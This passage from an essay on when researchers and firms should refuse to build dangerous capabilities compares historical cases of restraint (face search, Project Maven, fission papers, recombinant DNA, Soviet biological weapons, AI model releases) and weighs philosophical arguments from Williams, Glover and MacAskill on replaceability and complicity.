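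When a project needs everyone's consent, a single pessimist can block something worthwhile, so treaties that require unanimity will be agreed too rarely. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was able to block the 1939 plan to withhold fission papers in this way.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that following their advice would have improved history overall, because earlier societies already discouraged dissent too strongly. The post also argues that well-meaning loners are at most a minor factor in fields like weapons technology, where people understand the dangers. *The Progressive*'s staff are a counterexample. The objection is more persuasive as a case against deferring to the majority on every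 question than as a case for publishing a dangerous method, which nobody can take back.

A more serious limit, which a commenter on the post pointed out, is that the argument assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. Clearview was selling a product more than it was overestimating the public benefit of face search. The formula still gives the chance that somebody defects, but a company that stands to profit has little reason to raise its threshold or accept a vote.

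### When one refusal changes what others do

The biggest omission in both formulas is that they treat other people's decisions as fixed. If one of the five actors refuses for certain, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 41 to 34 per cent. If that refusal also halves the chance that each of the other four goes ahead, it falls to 19 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from the influence on others. In the delay formula, a refusal that lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.8 averts 3.6 years' worth of harm instead of 2.8.

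Influence can also make things worse. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's example in 2019, but OpenAI's announcement had also shown everyone that the model was worth copying. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft left Clearview with fewer competitors when they cut back their sales of face recognition to the police.

Competitors do not decide independently, because they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often answer to the same regulator. If each of five laboratories had a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent if they decided independently, but only 10 per cent if they always made the same decision.

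A refusal by the leader can also slow its rivals, because they learn from its work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Each month copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap, so it contributes less as the follower catches up. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from a published scenario and calculated from them that the follower must initially get about 81 per cent of its progress from copying. The 12 months is therefore an assumption, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that *D* can be longer than the leader's head start, and that a laboratory far behind the leader will slow hardly anyone by refusing.

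Rivals may also have their own reasons to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, a slower pace is stable and racing is not, because a firm alone in front would rather wait than risk its own business. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A firm in this model can therefore benefit from pausing, even without a promise from its rival. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

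This reasoning depends on the disaster hurting the firm that causes it. It might hold for an AI that escapes control or for mirror bacteria, but not for face search, where the harm falls on strangers and the seller keeps the profit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that could build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, they may both pause if they trust each other, or both race. In some cases the leader pauses but the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake, so the leader's refusal achieves a delay at best. These results depend on how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing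 the race, which nobody knows well. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The delay formula also assumes that if a rival builds the capability too, the two versions do no more harm than one. That is roughly true of a published method, but false of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, because each laboratory adds its own risk of an accident.

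### The eight cases compared

| Case | Capable rivals | Private gain | Would a violation show? | Penalty | Delay | How the restraint ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation classifier, 2017 | Almost anyone who could program | Academic credit | Only if someone published or sold it | None then; EU ban since 2025 | None | It never began; the researchers published |
| Face search, from 2011 | Few at first, many by about 2015 | High | Yes, once on sale | Fines and lawsuits | 0 to 3 years for police; over 9 years in mass-market products | Clearview defected; Meta resumed work |
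| Project Maven, 2018 | Several companies | High | Yes, but the customer wanted the work | None | Probably short | Palantir took over |
| Fission papers, 1939 and 1940 | Two groups in 1939; more later | Scientific credit | Yes, in journals | None in 1939; no publication from 1940 | Weeks, then up to 5 years | Paris published; later, the war ended |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Several laboratories | Credit, later patents | Usually | Loss of credit, later of funding | 7 months for most of the work | A conference agreed safety rules |
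| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | Grants and credit | Usually | None at first; later, loss of US funding | 1 year for follow-up work | The signers resumed; governments wrote rules |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None close | Small | Not in a secret programme | Loss of US funding since 2026 | Too early to measure | It still holds |
| AI models and findings, 2019–2026 | Several laboratories, months behind | High | Releases yes, internal work no | Almost none | About 2 to 7 months | Rivals caught up, or the company released the model |

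The longest delays came where somebody outside the group could punish a violation or remove the reward for it. Illinois's privacy law made face search expensive for a company of Meta's size. From 1940 the *Physical Review* could refuse to print fission papers. Embryo editing, which the table leaves out, fits the same pattern. He Jiankui broke the 2015 appeal in less than four years, but no other team has announced a birth from an edited embryo since China imprisoned him. Google's refusal to work on Maven had no such enforcement, because only the Pentagon could have punished a replacement, and the Pentagon was paying for the work.

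Having few rivals prolongs a delay less than one might expect. The 1939 plan needed only two groups to keep quiet, but it failed within weeks. AI companies have more rivals and much more money at stake, yet they have held capabilities back for months. A large private gain usually shortens the delay. Face search in mass-market products is the exception, because legal costs and bad publicity offset the gain.

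Delays were also longer when the work depended on a few people. A journal editor in 1940 and the suppliers of plasmids and enzymes in 1974 could see what others were doing and refuse to help. By contrast, anybody can post a language model online, and Clearview needed only the public's photographs from Google.

A short delay can succeed. The recombinant DNA pause ended after seven months because scientists had agreed on safeguards, as they had planned. The flu researchers resolved less during a longer pause.

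Eight cases are too few to prove any of this. The delays also differ in kind, since some concern a journal article and others a product or an experiment. Penalties tend to appear where the public already dislikes a technology, so the effect of the law is hard to separate from the effect of that dislike. The nine-year delay for face search applies only to what the largest companies sold, so it did not benefit a person whom the police identified with Clearview in 2018.

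### Larger collections of cases

In a forum comment, Matthijs Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. He said that many of the cases need much more analysis, and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AI are subjective.

The list in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay covers very different things. The flying shuttle, a weaving device, appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, are closer to the subject. Some of the explanations are disputable. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars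 partly to the more masculine image of petrol ones, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

A researcher cannot tell from a list like this how often refusing works, because it leaves out the times when people tried to hold a technology back and somebody built it anyway.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on in-depth studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. All three could have produced enormous benefits, and social norms did much to hold each of them back.

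Scientists had the most influence early on. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering research, which made it hard to fund. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. One respected dissenter can apparently end a norm as well as start one. The opposition also sustained itself, because critics objected to experiments on the grounds that geoengineering hadn't been shown to be safe, which only experiments could show.

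Nuclear power was already in use when opposition grew, so restraint took the form of regulation. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which kept the technology uncompetitive. Limiting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development long after the decision to limit it.

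The ethics boards that approve medical research had lopsided incentives when it came to challenge trials. People blame a board for approving a trial that goes wrong, but not for the deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. Researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These cases support the view that restraint can survive a strong incentive, but AI Impacts gives a good reason for doubt. It is unclear who would have collected the benefits of geoengineering, because cheaper climate protection helps the whole world and no company could have charged everyone for it. The incentive for any one actor may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. An AI company can charge for its product, so its incentive is much more direct. The norm on geoengineering also took hold while few people worked on it, whereas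 thousands of researchers have already built their careers on AI.

The restraint may also have been a mistake. AI Impacts estimates 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year from holding back nuclear power, and 100,000 to 1 million deaths from going without early COVID-19 challenge trials, although its summary of the same research mentions only "many thousands". If restraint is a mistake, *h* is negative in the delay formula, and a more effective refusal does more damage.

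### Abandoned AI systems and why they return

Chappidi and Singh studied abandoned AI systems and found that ethical concerns were a factor in most of the cases in their incident repository but few of those in their survey of practitioners. Limits on money, staff and other resources were a factor in 9 of the 17 survey cases but only 4 of the 91 repository cases.

The two sources disagree mainly because they collect different cases. The repository depends on public complaints, so it mostly misses projects that end before use, and this can distort its figures badly. Suppose organisations drop 100 systems, 80 before use and 20 after, and the public hears of 5 per cent of the early cases and half of the late ones. The repository would then contain 4 early cases and 10 late ones, so 71 per cent of its cases would be late, when the true figure is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any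 large difference in publicity has the same effect.

The survey has its own bias. Its 28 eligible respondents reported 23 systems that they thought were justified and 12 that their organisations had abandoned. Employees may also find it easier to report a lack of data than a moral objection that managers ignored.

Neither source records whether a competitor later built the same thing, so the study is much better evidence about why organisations stop than about whether stopping changes the outcome.

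Organisations that drop an AI system may later return to it, and sometimes they buy a similar one instead. Chappidi and Singh began with 143 repository entries that mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or similar step, and discarded 52. Some of those had not involved an AI system, and in others the owner had only changed the system or had brought it back. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit what they had dropped, for instance when they had more time, more available staff or a partner with experience in the field. Some organisations had stopped building because buying a similar system was cheaper or easier.

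Most of these reasons are temporary. Data become easier to collect, computing gets cheaper, and the manager who objected moves to another job. Few respondents described a formal process for deciding whether to build, so the next manager may not learn why the last one stopped. Meta followed a similar course on a much larger scale when it returned to face recognition after regulators relaxed. A law or a published condition for restarting would at least force someone to argue for the change in public.

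### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's conduct after the United States gave up biological weapons is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that refusal spreads. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks and began turning its laboratories over to cancer research. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

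The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided to expand its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates the approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force, and CISSM says it is still unknown whether it fully closed.

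Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that military commanders considered ending it, since nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious and well-connected biochemist, helped to save it. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and apparently saw weapons as the way to get money for genetic engineering. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the party leadership would not fund ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. He could also argue that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering for weapons too.

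By then the Americans had renounced biological weapons, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. When Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, visited the former American laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but they had little reason to correct a belief that brought in money.

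By the table's criteria, the small number of capable rivals and the weapons' doubtful military value should both have favoured restraint. But a violation was nearly undetectable and carried no penalty. Britain's draft of the treaty had included inspections and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Even within the Soviet general staff, only a few people knew about the programme. Most scientists abroad had never heard of the work, so they could not have shamed the colleagues doing it.

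This does not make Nixon's decision a mistake. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and closing its own programme removed one source of accidents like the one in the early 1970s, when smallpox escaped from a Soviet open-air weapons test and killed people on the mainland. If the Americans had openly continued, Ovchinnikov's argument would have been easier to make. But their refusal did not lead the Soviet Union to do the same, and the treaty gave other governments false confidence for years.

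Inspections might have weakened the claim that the Americans were cheating and made it harder for the Soviet Union to cheat. They would not have removed Ovchinnikov's other motive, which was to fund his science.

Inspections may also have to improve over time. In Gan's example of a pause between two AI powers, both sides keep adding computing power while they wait, so a side that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The other side then has less time to respond and has to monitor more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, and doubling that cost means neither side would join. Data centres are much easier to find than a room of bacterial cultures, but as AI Impacts points out, it may be hard to tell whether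 one is training a new AI or updating a search engine.

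## When declining is the right choice

A researcher who is certain that a rival will build a capability anyway still has to decide whether to build it. Philosophers have argued about this choice for half a century, often using the example of an imaginary chemist. Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate and cannot find a job. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare and wants to refuse. The older chemist answers that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another young chemist without George's scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

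### The argument for taking the job

On a utilitarian view, George should accept. The argument has five premises:

1. People should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally.
2. The laboratory will fill the post and carry on whatever George does.
3. The other chemist would advance the weapons faster than George.
4. The salary would help George's family.
5. Nothing else about the choice, such as George's distress or the example he sets, outweighs all this.

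In the delay model's terms, refusing makes things worse because a rival is certain to replace George at once and would do more harm.

Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thinks the fifth premise holds, although it looks like the weak one. If George feels guilty only because he believes he did wrong, a utilitarian has to regard the guilt as a mistake, and it is only one man's unhappiness. George is also too obscure to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Anyone who thinks George may refuse therefore has to reject the first premise or find something missing from the story.

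### What George's convictions count for

Williams rejects the first premise. A utilitarian compares a world in which George makes weapons with one in which his rival does, and picks the better one. Williams objects that this ignores the difference between a person's own actions, for which that person is "specially responsible", and the actions of others. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans change which outcome is better, it is hardly a conviction. Williams uses "integrity" to mean this connection between what people care about most deeply and what they do.

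For Williams, integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse even if refusing prevents nothing, but it does not follow that every chemist must refuse. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objected to how obvious utilitarians find such answers.

This reason depends on the convictions a person already has, so it gives the least scrupulous researchers the least reason to refuse. MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that convictions can also rest on a mistake. An environmentalist may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually harms the climate. But if taking the job and donating the salary would do more for the climate, the environmentalist's deeper commitment favours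 taking it. Friedrich Engels worked for years at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research, and few people would say he lacked integrity.

MacAskill's reply works for people who care only about results, but not for George if he thinks making nerve gas is wrong in itself.

### Glover's bandits and the weapons scientist

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) accepts that results decide what is right and asks when the excuse in his title is true. He first considers the weaker excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits return a week later with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each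 bandit can claim to have harmed no one, yet the villagers lose their whole lunch again.

Glover concludes that when small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each person has caused a fraction of it, even if their own contribution was too small to notice. By this reasoning, an engineer who makes one of a hundred small improvements to a surveillance system has caused a fraction of the harm it does.

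George's excuse is different, because somebody else would make the same contribution in his place. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not defeat it, because nothing would change if every scientist took weapons jobs that an equally able person would otherwise take.

Glover thinks the excuse often fails for other reasons. If George refuses, he can look for more useful research, whereas his rival probably does not choose jobs by their usefulness. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works slowly on purpose, he has to deceive people for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also compound, as when a party loses votes because it lost votes last time. Williams thought George too obscure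 for his example to matter, but that reason does not apply to a well-known AI researcher.

Sometimes declining would have none of these effects. If a scientist has no influence, a large family and no prospect of useful work, Glover accepts that he may have to take the job. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's resolve that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. In Glover's view, people who put this principle above results protect their own purity and leave others to suffer the consequences. One can admire someone who cannot bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he chose wrongly.

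Glover adds, half joking, that when the excuse does work it is sometimes better not to say so in public, and he hides this conclusion at the end of the paper. The joke reflects a serious worry, since people with a salary at stake are poor judges of whether the excuse works in their own case.

Glover also gives little weight to fairness. He sees nothing unfair in not voting when the result is certain, because staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas someone who stops pushing a car makes the others push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. A research pause is more like pushing the car, because a scientist who breaks it can take something from those who keep it, even if the break harms nobody else. Berg's group, for example, lost its lead in cloning by holding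 back.

### Complicity without making a difference

About 1,000 Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in one night, starting a firestorm that killed perhaps 35,000 civilians. One fewer aircraft would not have changed the number of deaths, so each of the 8,000 airmen could say that he made no difference. Levine uses the raid in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* to explain Kutz's view that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". Levine would not accuse any individual airman of homicide, but thinks there would be something wrong with one who didn't care. On Kutz's view, George is accountable for what the laboratory does from the day he joins, even if he is easily replaced.

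In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that no one can share in a wrong without helping to cause it. An accomplice makes a difference through what the main wrongdoer does. If making a difference means increasing the harm, then a fully replaceable George is not an accomplice. But Katz, writing about shoppers who buy from companies that do wrong, argues that an act can help cause a harm that would have happened anyway. If an army fires a shell that George designed, his work helped to kill people, even though his rival's shell would otherwise have killed them. This seems the more natural way to talk about causes, since nobody would say that a murder victim's death had no cause because a second killer was waiting.

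Complicity also comes in degrees. Reagle, in *What is complicity?*, sets out a formula from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is how responsible the person is, which depends on acting freely and knowing what the work is for. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and so no blame. A replaceable researcher has a lower *C* than an essential one, but it is still above zero. Suppose, with invented values, that *R* = 1, *B* = 10 and *C* = 0.3 for both George and his keen rival. If George hates the weapons, his *S* is 0 and his blame is 3. If his rival's *S* is 2, the rival's blame is 5.

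Reagle counts a researcher who develops a better face recognition algorithm as a contributor to later harm, though perhaps not a blameworthy one. Consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong. So a researcher's distance from the harm matters, as well as how easily they could be replaced, and many AI researchers work much further from the harm than George would.

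### How often anyone is fully replaceable

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once used replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised for having presented the idea too simply in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it wants most is usually better than the next candidate, sometimes by a lot. Anyone who took the job instead would also leave some other job undone. If half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the researcher is still responsible for adding the other half, which is itself a great harm.

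MacAskill's position seems to have become stricter too. In 2013 he argued that it is often better to earn money for charity in a morally controversial career than in a worse-paid innocent one. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), he concludes that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger.

AI laboratories pay some researchers enormous salaries because they are hard to replace. Someone who accepts such a salary cannot easily claim that the next candidate would have done just as well. The older chemist's argument is more believable from a junior engineer doing routine work.

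### Refusing the work or making it less harmful

Since 2020 the American Institute of Architects has forbidden its members to design execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) traces the ban to a campaign that Raphael Sperry started in 2003. The harm-reduction argument against the ban is that if states are going to build these rooms anyway, prisoners may be better off if the architect cares about them.

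That argument is weak for an execution chamber, because a better-designed chamber still kills the person inside. It is stronger for a solitary cell, where more daylight might make confinement easier to bear. UN officials, however, consider prolonged solitary confinement a form of torture. Prisons can still hire architects outside the institute, so the ban mainly withholds the profession's approval from these rooms.

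Chelsea Barabas faced a similar choice as a doctoral student at MIT. Her team hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would treat defendants as the problem and help to keep an unjust system running. Her team applied the method to judges instead, building a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

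The researcher's refusal to build a better algorithm is easier to defend because she used the same skills for something else. But if courts keep using a bad algorithm, the defendants it wrongly keeps in jail are harmed by her decision. The disagreement is partly about what a better algorithm would do. Refusing to build it is hard to justify if it would get many people released this year, but if it would mainly give judges a scientific-looking reason to do what they already do, improving the algorithm could make the system last longer.

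Accuracy alone does not determine whether researchers should build face recognition. Police in Michigan held Robert Williams, a Black man, for 30 hours after a system wrongly matched him to a thief. More accurate software would make such arrests rarer, but would also make it easier to follow people who have done nothing wrong.

Staying to reduce harm makes the most sense for someone who controls part of the outcome. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used his earnings to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. As MacAskill says, hardly anyone thinks he should have refused. But Schindler was in charge of his factories and could count the people he saved, and a junior researcher who joins a weapons project hoping to slow it down has neither advantage.

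An engineer may be right to stay on a project and still have something to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* gives the example of a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overloaded lifeboat. He may have saved as many lives as possible, but it would be wrong to tell him to think no more about it. An engineer who still feels uneasy about a project is also more likely to notice when the reasons for staying no longer hold.

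### What abstention costs

Refusing can deprive people of benefits they will never know they missed, such as the vaccines that earlier COVID-19 challenge trials might have brought sooner. MacAskill makes a related argument using the example of Sophie, an engineer who could work for a petrochemical company and give most of her pay to charity. If her replacement would cause the same emissions and give nothing, the world's poorest people would all want her to take the job.

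This argument is persuasive when the people who bear the harm also get the benefit. Carbon dioxide affects everyone a little, but a surveillance tool may help shopkeepers and harm a minority. MacAskill accepts that if a job harms people who would otherwise have been spared, without reducing the total harm, its benefits must be much larger than its harms. The reply does not work for medical research, where abstaining can do too much harm because the patients who wait may be the same people the caution is supposed to protect.

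Defenders may also need the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, looked for and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and brought forward their own move to newer standards. Researchers can often meet this need by doing the work and keeping the method private, which is a reason to hold publication rather than decline the work. The need is a much weaker reason to build something when no defence exists, as with a capability that works from people's faces, which they cannot replace.

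Another drawback of declining is that careful people leave a field to careless ones. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release and all 20 resign, nobody is left to object. People inside also learn things that outsiders do not. Mozilla's podcast *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022) tells how Laura Nolan, an engineer at Google, heard about Project Maven in 2017 because her team would have to help build isolated data centres for it. Few people even at Google knew of the project then. She objected internally and then quit, which freed her to use what she had learned there. She later spoke at the United Nations against autonomous weapons.

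Managers can also ignore objectors who will never leave. MacAskill warns that people who join a profession for altruistic reasons may come to share their colleagues' values, and this can happen to careful researchers too. Declining one project while staying in the field, as Barabas did, avoids some of the loss of careful researchers. But there is no good answer to that loss if all of them avoid the most dangerous area.

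Restraint can also spread to harmless work. Joanna Kempner and colleagues wrote in 2005 about self-censorship among scientists, and American rules on dangerous pathogens later stopped research on tuberculosis. The areas of AI research that raise concern are similarly broad. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *What should we do when Artificial Intelligence crosses ethical lines?*, the information scientist Katie Shilton lists four kinds of worrying research: tools that someone could use against a population, systems that push people into ill-fitting categories, automated weapons, and fake news or images. A nervous student could decide that all work on location tracking, including software for finding lost hikers, belongs to the first kind.

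Narrow objections deter fewer harmless projects. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor in Belgium, has asked journals to investigate about 60 specific articles. He told Mozilla that eight papers, on DNA profiling and ethnic face recognition, had since been retracted. Researchers can read those cases and see what the objection was. Still, nobody can count the harmless projects that people never proposed, so nobody can know whether even narrow objections deter too much.

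### Six questions before building

These arguments suggest six questions for someone deciding whether to build a capability:

1. How grave is the harm, and could anyone reverse it? People can repair software, but they cannot undo an execution.
2. Is there a good use that does not depend on the harmful one? Software that reads heart scans has one, and an execution chamber does not.
3. What would this work add to what already exists? The answer should cover accuracy, cost and ease of use, because a cheaper tool can do harm even if the idea is old.
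4. Could a warning work without a working system? A written argument, a test on a harmless trait or a private report may be enough.
5. Who would do the work instead, how soon, and how much worse would their version be? "Someone" is not an answer.
6. Would refusing openly, or together with others, change what anyone else does?

The first two should carry the most weight, because they depend least on guesses about rivals. If the harm is grave and permanent and there is no separate good use, only very strong evidence of a worse replacement would justify going ahead. If the harm is modest and reversible, even a small benefit may be enough.

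The sixth question matters because a group is harder to replace than one person. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the magazine Science for the People that the weapons threatening mass killing could not exist without the enthusiastic cooperation of computer professionals. An army can replace any one of these professionals but not all of them. Science for Peace, a scientists' group, likewise argues that pledges to refuse harmful jobs achieve little if their only effect is that someone else does the work.

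### Inferring religion from the way people walk

Suppose a hospital laboratory studies falls by filming volunteers as they walk, and its questionnaire asks their religion. A doctoral student proposes training a model to infer religion from the videos. The model might work by detecting incidental differences. A long robe shortens the stride, and volunteers from one congregation may all have been filmed on a day when the camera was at a different angle.

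The model could do grave harm even if it were inaccurate. Suppose the same 50,000 people pass through a station every day, and 1,000 of them belong to a persecuted faith. The model flags 80 per cent of those 1,000 and 10 per cent of everyone else.

| Whom the police stop | Believers | Other people | Share who are believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged on one day | 800 | 4,900 | 14% |
| Anyone flagged three days in a row | 512 | 49 | 91% |

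The second row assumes that cameras can recognise the same person each day and that the model's mistakes are independent. The mistakes would not be independent, because the model would tend to wrongly flag somebody with an unusual walk every time, so the true share would probably lie between the figures in the two rows. Either way, a poor score on a single video would offer little reassurance. According to Moreau, several Chinese suppliers already sell video systems that tag people by ethnicity, Uighurs in particular, and someone the police detain cannot get the lost years back.

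It is hard to think of a good use that requires the religious label. A hospital that wants to provide the right food or a chaplain can ask its patients. Research on falls needs the videos but not the column for religion, so the student could delete that column.

A model that infers religion from how people walk would extend existing surveillance, because it could work at a distance and on people who cover their faces. It would also expose converts, whom a system that looks for ethnicity would miss. But a state that already has informants and phone records might learn little from it. Such a state could also build the model without the student, by filming its citizens and looking up their religion in its own files. A private company would find that harder, because few videos of people walking are labelled with religion. The hospital's refusal would therefore do more to stop companies than governments.

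Most people who consider these answers would probably agree that the student should not build a product to infer people's religion, which the EU's AI Act already bans selling or using in the EU. They would be more likely to disagree about a private test. If the hospital wants to share its videos with other researchers, it needs to know whether the videos reveal the volunteers' religion. The student could train a model, report the result to the hospital and delete everything. An opponent would say the hospital can assume the videos reveal religion and restrict access. The opponent is right if restricting access would hinder little research. But if dozens of groups need the videos to prevent falls, the test is probably worth doing.

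People disagree more about publishing a positive result. A supporter would use Kosinski's defence that the public deserves to know what is possible, and could add that lawmakers outside Europe may ignore a danger nobody has measured. An opponent would reply that police forces would also learn from the result that the idea works, and that people cannot easily protect themselves by changing how they walk. Much depends on whether governments are already trying this, which neither side can easily find out. Without evidence that they are, the student could warn regulators with an experiment on a harmless trait instead of religion, such as whether volunteers had a heavy bag on one shoulder.

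Even openly refusing to infer religion from the way people walk has a drawback, because the announcement spreads the idea. The hospital could instead ask other gait laboratories to stop recording religion alongside their videos. This would remove the labels that a company would need, without requiring anyone to announce a result.

The student might later get a job offer from a company that sells such a system, knowing that a keener candidate will take the job if they refuse. Williams would give weight to the student's convictions, while Glover would first ask what else the student could do. Moreau says that people in technology have the "superpower" of being able to leave and find another job. If the student has other offers, Glover's exception for the desperate scientist does not apply, and both philosophers' arguments favour refusing. The two arguments could lead to different conclusions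 if the student has a sick child and no other offer.
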